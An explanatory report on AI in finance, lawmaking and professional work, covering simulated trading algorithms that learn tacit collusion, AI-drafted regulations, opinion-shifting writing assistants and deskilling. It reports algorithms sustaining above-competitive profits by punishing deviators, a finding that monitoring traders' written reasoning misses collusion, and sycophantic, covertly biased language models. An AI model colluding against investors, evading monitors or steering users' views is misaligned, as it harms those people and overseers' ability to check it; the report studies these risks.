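Both speculators earn more if they both limit their buying, but each could earn still more by buying extra while the other does not. Economists therefore expect such restraint to collapse unless something enforces it. The extra profit from restraint comes from whoever sold to the speculators. Restraint also makes the price less informative, since it reflects only half of the good news instead of two thirds.

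In the experiments, an algorithm called Q-learning took the place of each speculator. It keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for taking action a (an amount to trade) in situation s. The situation consists of the last period's price and true value and the current period's value. After each trade the algorithm updates one cell of the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

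Here α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and ρ how much future profit counts. At first the algorithm mostly tries actions at random, but over time it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithms had no channel for communicating and no information about who else was trading, but they still settled on profits above the competitive level across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. They did so in two ways.

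Early in training, aggressive trading looks profitable because the opponents are acting at random. Once every algorithm trades aggressively, its profits fall to the competitive level. Occasional experiments then show that cautious trading earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately on the news. A moderate move is a sign that the others were also cautious, and as long as they all stay cautious, prices keep moving moderately, so the pattern sustains itself. After a strong price move, the algorithms all trade aggressively for a time, which punishes any algorithm that abandoned caution, even though nobody designed it to.

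This works only if speculators can tell from prices what the others did. When there is a lot of random trading, they can't distinguish a rival's large order from noise. The pattern also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors. Speculators must then trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, so the price shows little about whether one of them deviated from the pattern.

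**Giving up too early on aggressive trading.** In those other conditions the algorithms still earned too much because of a learning error known in the paper as "over-pruning". Suppose, with invented numbers, that aggressive trading earns 100 on average and cautious trading 90, but that aggressive profits vary much more with the noise traders' luck. If a lucky run raises the algorithm's estimate for aggressive trading to 130, it keeps trading that way, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. If an unlucky run lowers the estimate to 70, the algorithm switches to cautious trading and, because it has almost stopped experimenting, never gets the results that would correct the estimate.

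Noise turns into bias here because an algorithm that stops collecting evidence after bad luck becomes biased towards caution. Several algorithms of the same design develop the same bias, and all of them profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it may be the more worrying result because it requires neither informative prices nor responses to rivals. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the speculators' restraint makes prices less informative and harms liquidity, the ease with which others can trade without moving the price.

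### How far the simulations apply to real markets

A simulation is well suited to showing that something is possible. Unlike in a real market, the researchers know the asset's true value, can calculate the competitive profit exactly, and can change the amount of noise while holding everything else constant. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that traders must communicate, or intend to cooperate, to keep profits above the competitive level.

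The paper can't show how often this happens in real markets. Its simulated speculators are few, use simple tables and play the same kind of game until their behaviour settles. Real firms use varied methods, retrain them and face new rivals. Bad trades made while experimenting also cost them real money, so they may experiment less. The paper was under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, according to Dou's page, and the working-paper version had not been peer reviewed.

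Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny any agreement or intent in their paper. They define collusion by its results: the group earns profits above the competitive level, and a member could earn even more for one period by breaking from the group. The label makes little difference to an investor who gets a worse price, but it matters a great deal in law, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

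Economists also disagree about whether learning algorithms really punish one another. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites several studies that attribute high prices among simulated sellers to the learning process itself, and one in which more advanced algorithms based on neural networks came closer to the competitive result. These findings would weaken the punishment explanation but not the over-pruning one, which already relies on faulty learning.

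Researchers have since found similar behaviour at other stages of trading. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) simulated two learning algorithms that each had to sell a large holding of the same asset. When one departed from the pattern they had settled into, the other responded in a way that punished it. The paper builds on experiments by Lillo and Macrì in which such algorithms achieved lower trading costs than competition would predict. Investors selling the asset would gain at the buyers' expense. When market makers behave this way, investors bear the cost. Cont and Xiong (2024) found that simulated learning market makers settled on spreads wider than the competitive level, according to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024).

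All of these results come from artificial markets. They are a good reason to look for the same patterns in real trading records, but they can't be used to estimate what investors are losing now. Reading the written reasoning of language-model traders may not be enough to check them, since *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites a finding by Lee and Park (2026) that such monitoring misses collusion.

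### Five features that could amplify a shock

In work for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti and colleagues examine how AI could help turn trouble at one firm into trouble for the whole system. They start from weaknesses that finance has always had: borrowing, institutions that hold the same assets or depend on one another, services with few suppliers, and promises to repay quickly backed by assets that take time to sell. They list eleven features of AI that could make these weaknesses worse, and single out five in a later policy note. The table compares their reasoning with the British survey's findings.

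| Feature | How it could amplify a shock | Evidence from British firms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring difficulty | Firms and regulators can't see how exposures connect until a crisis reveals them | Only about half report ongoing monitoring of AI |
| Concentration | A failure at one supplier affects many firms, and switching is expensive | Three providers account for 79% of cloud and computing relationships |
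| Model uniformity | Similar models lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time | Not measured |
| Overreliance | Users follow a model beyond what it can do, then abandon it suddenly after an error | For the most important outside systems, 81% rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts |
| Speed | Losses spread before anyone can stop the process | Not measured |

The evidence is strongest for concentration, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, has also studied. The survey's other figures are less direct evidence, because a firm that relies on a supplier's assurances may have good reasons to trust it, and a firm that monitors its AI may do so badly. The problems of uniformity and speed have a plausible mechanism but have not been measured. The Bank of England is running simulations of whether AI agents would "herd", or all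 trade in the same direction, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

On this account, losing trust in a model can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Suppose twenty funds use similar risk models and one of the models turns out to understate the danger of a certain bond. All twenty may try to sell before the others, and the price could fall much further than the error justifies. As with demand forecasts in extreme weather, models trained on data from few crises may be especially prone to such errors.

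Even so, Cecchetti and colleagues think that adjusting existing tools is probably enough for now, without an entirely new set of rules. These tools include bank capital requirements and the circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp price move. Halts may have to cover more markets and happen more often. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a similar view from Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. He argued in November 2026 that handing decisions to an agent whose aims differ from one's own is an old problem in finance, and he asked for better governance and accountability instead of new regulation.

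### A crash compared with a steady small cost

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss before the close. Automated selling contributed to this "flash crash", at a time when most trading software still followed fixed rules. Such software can be dangerous even though it does not learn. For example, a program told to sell a set share of recent trading volume will sell faster in a panic because volume is rising, regardless of price.

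Everyone watching the market that day could see something had gone wrong. Investigators could examine the trades, and regulators could tighten the circuit breakers. Trading halts work against this type of failure because the price move triggers them.

A small, steady cost triggers no alarm. Suppose that learned execution software makes each purchase 0.01% more expensive than it should be. On a pension fund's $50 million order for shares priced at $50, that is $5,000, or half a cent a share. The share price may easily move by 50 cents in a day, so the manager has no reason to question the result. A fund that buys $10 billion of shares a year would lose $1 million annually, and its members would receive slightly smaller pensions without learning why.

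Competition is a good reason to worry less about this. Large investors measure their trading costs closely and can move their business elsewhere. A fund can assign similar orders at random to several brokers, compare the average costs and drop the most expensive broker, although it needs a great many orders to detect a difference this small. If market makers' spreads are too wide, a newcomer can profit by offering slightly better prices and taking their business. In the simplified market above, a speculator who trades aggressively while rivals hold back makes $20,250 instead of $18,000, so a better algorithm could easily profit at the expense of one that had wrongly given up on aggressive trading.

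The reply is convincing when the fault is in one broker's software. It is weaker when all the brokers' software has the same bias, because comparing brokers shows only the differences between them. Newcomers may not help much either if they buy similar models or if, as in the punishment pattern, undercutting brings a response that wipes out the gain. Small investors make too few trades to run the comparison and depend on large investors to keep brokers honest. To detect a cost shared by all the brokers, a fund would need to compare them with something outside the group, for instance by giving a random sample of its orders to human traders or to a simple algorithm with a fixed schedule.

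## AI in drafting laws and regulations

Governments have begun to use AI to help write laws, even though they can seldom compare versions of a law the way investors can compare brokers' software, because they normally adopt one version and apply it to everyone. They rely mostly on checks designed for human drafters.

### From policy to adopted text

Legislatures pass statutes, and government agencies write more detailed regulations under powers that the statutes give them. Both usually start with policy instructions, in which ministers or agency heads state what they want to achieve. Staff then research the existing law and write a draft, and lawyers check it. The public can often comment before officials or legislators amend and adopt the text. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments on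 it, and answer every significant comment when they issue the final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency leaves significant comments unanswered.

Language models could help at nearly every step of making laws and regulations. The table below combines accounts by two lawyers, Ascher on American regulations in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) and Al Ahdal on the United Arab Emirates in *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (2025). Many of these uses are still proposals, but American agencies have used AI to categorise comments for years, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

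| Step | What AI may do | Human check that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy instructions | Summarise the arguments for different options | Ministers or agency heads choose the policy |
| Research | Find and summarise related laws and rulings | Lawyers read the sources it cites |
| Draft | Propose wording | Drafters edit the text |
| Legal check | Flag conflicts with other laws | Lawyers confirm or dismiss each conflict |
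| Consultation | Sort and summarise comments | Staff judge the arguments and reply |
| Amendment | Propose changes and forecast their effects | Officials or legislators accept or reject them |
| Adoption | No role in either account | The responsible person or body signs or votes |

A lawyer can confirm fairly quickly that a draft fits one court ruling, but confirming that it fits every relevant ruling means redoing the research. Ascher concludes that agencies shouldn't use a model's output when checking it takes about as much effort as doing the work without the model.

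Rereading a random sample of public comments may not reveal what an agency's sorting software has missed. If the software leaves two important comments out of its summary of 10,000, an employee who rereads 200 at random has only about a 4% chance of finding either. Ascher suggests better tests. An agency could run the software on comments about an old rule and compare the result with its own earlier analysis, or check whether a new summary covers the comments that staff already consider significant. Staff are more likely to know in advance what large organisations think, though, so the second test could fail to show that the software left out a good point from someone they don't know.

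At a discussion described in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary*, one participant proposed that AI should sort and summarise public comments while people evaluate their substance. These tasks are hard to separate, because staff can't evaluate an argument that never reaches them. Commenters can use language models too. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, pointed out that agencies group mass-campaign comments by similar wording. A campaign can use a language model to phrase the same idea in many ways, which makes its comments harder to group.

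Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. An official who asks why a rule is too costly will probably get a list of costs, and in a long conversation the model may start to treat the official's assumption as settled. Ascher therefore recommends that reviewers see the prompts as well as the output. He also recommends asking the same question more than once, because differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty. Repetition may not reveal bias, however, because a biased model can give the same wrong answer every time.

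### The Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI throughout this process. On 14 April 2025 its Cabinet approved a "Regulatory Intelligence" system and a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the work. Officials want the system to link federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. The system would then use data on the laws' effects to recommend changes.

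The best-known figure is 70%, but reports differ on what it measures. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the UAE government expected to shorten the legislative process by as much as 70%, which would cut a ten-month process to three months. Other reports describe a process up to 70% faster, which, taken literally, would cut ten months to almost six. Both versions cover the whole process of issuing a law, not just drafting. The Cabinet's General Secretariat also described going "from months to weeks" in UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). None of these accounts gives the present duration or explains how officials made the estimate.

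In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Its main idea is a "digital twin", a continuously updated virtual copy of the country's laws and how they operate. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, users could ask which laws apply to a situation or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. The system would also look for gaps and conflicts, draft new text within limits that people set, and measure the effects of each new law against defined targets. The white paper's principles include transparency, security, ethical use and continuous improvement. They also put coherence and clarity ahead of faster lawmaking, although publicity has focused mostly on speed.

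Under the white paper's approach to oversight, "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", AI assists legislators and people make the decision at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The protection this gives will depend partly on how much time reviewers have. If human review takes two months of a ten-month process and the process shrinks to three months, reviewers will need two-thirds of the new schedule or have to work faster. Al Ahdal recommends compulsory human review at each stage, a record of approvals, and regular audits of models and data for bias, with independent oversight. The consultancy PwC helped write the white paper and is helping to design the system, so the paper is not a disinterested assessment.

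The system was still under development in November 2026, 19 months after the Cabinet approved it. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report of a speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, gives 2027 as the target for opening it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists. AI agents would identify gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The report mentions no law written with the system and no measured time savings. In January, Al Hammadi said the government had updated 90% of federal legislation, according to *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) from the state news agency WAM. She described the updates as preparation for the system, so they are not evidence of what it can do.

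The General Secretariat wants to connect laws directly to government databases so that it can monitor and enforce them immediately, which could make drafting errors more harmful. A clerk who applies a badly written definition may notice that it gives absurd results, but software could apply it to thousands of people before anyone noticed. The Cabinet has also set a target of moving 50% of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. In her November speech, Al Hammadi said that if an AI agent issues trade licences, applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and to challenge a wrong or biased decision.

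### Writing and repealing rules in the United States

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini language model, citing the department's records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air, prevent gas pipelines from exploding and stop trains carrying toxic chemicals from derailing.

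More than 100 employees had seen a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Given a few keywords, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but another employee said it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft and that "we want good enough". At that speed, one employee could generate 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a proper review takes 40 hours, those drafts would occupy 24 reviewers for a week. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, since the change of president in January 2025. Ascher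 argues that agencies should use language models only as fast as their staff can review the output, and he views any plan to automate most of a rulemaking task with "extreme skepticism".

According to an employee briefed on the matter, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Even after publication, outsiders would need the model's first draft to judge how much the staff had changed.

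Other federal plans would use AI to repeal regulations. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed using it to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents for doing so. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes such plans, describes a reported tool called SweetREX that could choose a rule for repeal, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the final text. Each agency would decide whether a person had to approve the results. If the tool missed a rule's benefit when choosing it for repeal, it might also give too little weight to comments that pointed out that benefit.

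On 8 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered state agencies to review their regulations, in what her administration calls the largest regulatory review in the state's history. Her office used AI methods from RegLab, a Stanford University research group, to search 18 million words of rules, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Cutting Red Tape* (2026). PoliticsNY's *Hochul announces ‘regulatory reset’ aimed at reviewing state regulations* (2026) reports that the search identified thousands of regulations for review.

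Some of the review is easy to check. The order covers requirements for faxes, cheques, multiple paper copies and handwritten signatures, according to Orrick's *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026). Anyone can read a regulation and see whether it requires a fax. If the search misses such a requirement, the rule stays in force as before, which does little new harm.

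The order also covers rules that impose significant costs on small businesses or individuals without a clear public benefit, and these are much harder to identify. A rule's costs often appear in its text as forms, fees and deadlines, but its benefit may be that it prevents an accident. Software that judged rules from their text alone could therefore undervalue safety rules. The reports that agencies must write raise a similar problem. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, said in The New York Times' *Fax and Telegram?* (2026) that some of these are important regardless of how many people read them.

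### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

Most of these plans depend on people to correct the AI's text, but the text may influence their judgement as they do so. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,506 people in the United States. Each participant wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word, request another or ignore it. All participants then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinion in each sentence of the posts.

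People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The researchers scored each sentence from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), and each assistant moved the average by about 0.29. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary, was 0.58. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives d, a common measure of effect size, which was 0.5.

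The effect on people's own opinions was smaller. In the survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The effect size (d) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.22 means a random person who had used the favourable assistant would be more favourable than a random unaided person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. This difference is too small to notice in one person but could matter across a large population.

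Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The assistants moved the average score by 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways. Only 30% of participants recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced when these opposed their own view, and only 10% did when the suggestions supported it.

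Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) extended the work to policy questions in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Its topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting by people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

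Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That figure comes from a news aggregator and is less reliable than the overall finding. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that warning people beforehand or explaining the bias afterwards did not reduce the shift.

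More specific information may reduce people's reliance on an AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an overview of an AI's values became less inclined to accept its suggestions. But most of the suggestions were neutral towards those values, so the overview may have made people warier in general without helping them recognise a biased suggestion.

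None of these experiments involved legal drafting. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used strongly biased assistants and chose a topic on which they expected few people to have firm views. They paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and their survey could not show how long the change in opinion lasted. Professional drafters know their subject, spend longer on a text and have colleagues who check it. But they might use the same assistant every day, and they are less likely to have a firm opinion about a technical definition than about the death penalty.

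### A default number that survives every check

In a hypothetical case, a minister wants a regulation requiring water systems in larger towns to have generators that can run their pumps for three days. The policy instructions don't define "larger". A drafter asks a language model for a first version, and it applies the rule to systems that serve more than 10,000 people, a threshold common in its training data. Nobody carries out a careful comparison of costs and risks, which would have favoured a threshold of 5,000.

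The drafter searches existing law and finds 10,000 in four other regulations, so the number looks well established. The lawyers find the definition clear, within the minister's powers and consistent with the other four. During consultation, water companies object to the cost of running generators for three days. Two small towns ask for a lower threshold, but the software groups their letters with 50 requests for exemptions under "changes to scope". Staff read in the summary that most people who commented on scope wanted the rule to cover fewer systems. The minister reduces the generator requirement from three days to two and signs the regulation.

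If 200 water systems each serve between 5,000 and 10,000 people, with an average of 7,000, the regulation leaves 1.4 million people without the protection a better analysis would have given them. The reviewers did their jobs reasonably well. They had reason to check whether 10,000 was acceptable, and it was, but none of them was responsible for finding a better number.

A reviewer who saw the prompt, as Ascher recommends, could have noticed that the number came from the model and not from the minister. Asking the model a second time would probably have produced 10,000 again. The next drafter who searches the law will find that number in five regulations instead of four.

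### Why a draft has no ground truth

Some parts of a draft have right answers. A lawyer can check whether a cited statute exists, and in the Department of Transportation's demonstration, an employee who knew what a rule should contain could see that legal text was missing. The backup power requirement can't be checked this way, because once the country adopts a threshold of 10,000 people, nobody can observe what would have happened with 5,000. If a storm cuts off power in a town of 7,000 ten years later and the taps run dry, the storm will look like the cause. Even perfect knowledge of the consequences wouldn't settle where to set the threshold, because people disagree about how much to spend on protecting small towns.

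Courts can't supply the missing answer either, because judges who review American federal rules look for "reasoned decisionmaking", according to Notice & Comment, and a language model can write a plausible justification for either number. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. A fluent explanation could also mislead readers if someone wrote it after the model had chosen the number.

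The Emirates' digital twin might provide part of the evidence by simulating a law before adoption and measuring its effects afterwards. The measurements could reveal costs that officials had overlooked, but the simulated results of an alternative law would still depend on the model's assumptions. If the same system proposed the threshold, simulated it and evaluated the results, one wrong assumption could distort all three steps.

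Real trials provide better evidence where they are possible. The Emirates also has a Legislation Lab, which tests new technologies that existing law blocks or does not cover. Al Hammadi said in November that self-driving vehicles were operating commercially after successful tests through the lab, and that the Cabinet was preparing rules for them. For the waterworks, a government could try 5,000 in some regions and 10,000 in others, but it might have to wait many years for enough power cuts to compare them.

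### The comparison with human drafters

Legislators have always relied on text written by others. Professional drafters write most bills, lobbyists offer finished amendments, and advocacy groups circulate model bills for legislators in many places to copy. Brookings notes that American agencies have sometimes had contractors draft their regulations, which can introduce conflicts of interest. Ascher points out that senior officials have always had to delegate work to fallible subordinates. A human drafter could easily have copied the figure of 10,000 from an older regulation, and a language model may well be less biased than a lobbyist.

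So a clause is not necessarily worse than what legislators use now just because a language model wrote it. AI even has an advantage over lobbyists, because a government can give a model the same instructions a thousand times, with small variations, and count how often it suggests 10,000.

However, people usually know what a lobbyist wants and can allow for it, whereas most participants in Jakesch's experiment thought a biased assistant was balanced. A junior lawyer may also remember that a number was a guess, while a model may generate a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice. People also draft slowly, which limits how much text reviewers receive.

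Writing a rule also makes the drafter think about it. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law quoted by Ascher, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." For example, a drafter who has typed "more than" and needs a number may phone the minister's office to ask for one, but has less reason to call if a model has supplied the complete sentence.

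## How each deployment and update increases dependence

A legislative drafting office that has used a language model for a month can easily write the next clause without it. Ten years later the office might struggle, because it has hired fewer drafters, promised ministers faster bills and stopped updating its old templates. Each change could have been sensible at the time, and the office could have come to depend on the model without anyone deciding that it should.

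### From a trial to a tool nobody can drop

In a careful trial, staff keep using the old method while the new tool runs beside it, as in the "shadow mode" that Idaho National Laboratory recommends for utilities. They compare the results, and their work doesn't suffer if the tool fails. The trial is also the organisation's best chance to find out how good the tool is, because people and software handle the same cases independently. Once staff begin their work from the tool's output, that comparison is no longer possible.

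People then start to plan around the tool's speed. At California's grid operator, CAISO, the AI system's nightly report on planned outages is ready before reviewers start their day, according to Khuhro, whose company supplies the system. Looking up a procedure or a network diagram used to take minutes and now takes seconds. After a few months of this, a manager will reasonably set shifts and deadlines assuming the report will be there in the morning. Losing the tool for a day would then make the work late, even though everyone would still know how to do it.

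Whether the workload also grows depends on the job. The number of outage requests depends mostly on how much maintenance the grid needs, so faster reviews shouldn't produce many more. But an agency that can draft a regulation in 20 minutes, as an official at the US Department of Transportation hoped, can start many more rules than before. An investment firm could use AI to follow 5,000 companies instead of 500. Once its clients expect coverage of all 5,000, it can't go back to having people do all the reading without dropping most of the companies.

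Meanwhile, staff stop practising the old method, and nobody updates its spreadsheets, checklists and training courses. The people who knew it best retire, and their replacements learn the job with the tool. Khuhro says that grid operators often have less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors did. Operators who come to rely on a new function have no old method to go back to. For example, CAISO's system shows reviewers a map of the spare capacity of each grid in its region, a view that did not exist before.

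Other software may also start to use the tool's output. CAISO's AI strategy has three tiers, each building on the one before: general tools for staff productivity, AI built into existing software to support decisions, and custom models and agents based on its own data. Khuhro writes that "each successful deployment lowers the cost of the next", which is plausible because later projects can reuse the same cleaned data and connections. The first deployment also becomes harder to remove. If a scheduling program, a market model and a report to regulators all use the tool's list of flagged outages, switching the tool off breaks all of them, and staff may not know about some of these links until then.

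These changes can happen in a different order, and an organisation can stop partway. A manager can change a shift pattern within a week, but replacing reviewers who have left may take a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "erosion of control" among the ways people could lose control of AI. Dependence that reinforced itself across a whole society could plausibly lead to such erosion.

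### Losing the tool at 500 cases a day

A hypothetical example can show how much of the problem comes from workload and how much from lost skill. Ten reviewers each spend 45 minutes on a case and finish ten cases a day, so the team completes 100. An AI system that gathers the documents and drafts an assessment then cuts the time to nine minutes a case, and the team completes 500 a day. The organisation is accepting 500 new cases a day when the tool stops working one morning.

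If the reviewers can still work by hand as well as before, they complete 100 cases on a day without the tool and add 400 to a backlog. When the tool returns, the team still has 500 new cases a day to handle. With overtime it might complete 550, which leaves 50 a day for the backlog, so each day of outage would take eight days of overtime to clear. In general, an outage of d days creates a backlog of d × (A − M) cases, which takes d × (A − M)/(C − A) days to clear, where A is the number of new cases a day, M is the number the team can complete a day by hand, and C is the number it can complete a day with the tool and overtime.

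The last two columns of the table assume that the reviewers are out of practice and need an hour per case instead of 45 minutes, so the team completes 75 cases a day by hand.

| Working days without the tool | Backlog, skills intact | Days of overtime to clear it | Backlog, out of practice | Days of overtime to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8 | 425 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,125 | 42.5 |
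| 12 | 4,800 | 96 | 5,100 | 102 |

Slower manual work barely changes the backlog. The team depends on the tool because its organisation accepted five times as many cases, and that would still be true if every reviewer practised by hand each week. Lost skill would matter more for quality, since reviewers who are out of practice may also miss more errors in the cases they complete.

The organisation could have used the time savings differently. If it had kept the workload at 100 cases a day and cut the team to two people, it could handle only 20 cases a day without the tool, again a fifth of what it needs. If it had instead kept all ten reviewers on the same workload and used the spare time for closer checks, it could lose the tool without a backlog. But few managers can justify paying ten reviewers indefinitely when two can do the work.

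During an outage, the team would use its 100 reviews on the most urgent cases, which might prevent most of the harm. But if the AI system also sorted cases by urgency, the reviewers would first have to do that themselves. Skimming 500 cases at five minutes each would take about 42 of the team's 75 working hours, leaving time for only 44 full reviews. Managers may then be tempted to approve the rest unread.

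### What happens to unaided skill

Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors sometimes worked with it and sometimes without.

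The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, on days without it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

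Poland also suspended its national screening programme that winter, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that a heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

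Another of the study's results supports this caution. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 points, so one would have expected an increase. Perhaps the doctors became less attentive even when the software was on, or they were tired, or the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas.

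Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, that many randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. These trials compare examinations with and without AI by doctors who use it regularly. If regular use makes those doctors worse without AI, the comparison group is weaker than normal. A grid operator would make the same mistake if it measured a tool's value by turning it off for a week. The result would show how staff who are used to the tool manage without it, not how they worked before they had it.

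A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory test but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

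| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on alternate days | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, though the less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. The trial does not rule out a moderate decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The software also had no measurable effect on the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to become less careful.

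Both studies could be right, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians had to work without it for months. Any effect may fade once people know the software won't be available. The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations unaided, so a drop in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability.

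Experiments on attention fit that explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the detection software was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both results look like automation bias. In a published reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

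The evidence of deskilling is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues, who describe their work as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with the software got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study used past records from only six doctors.

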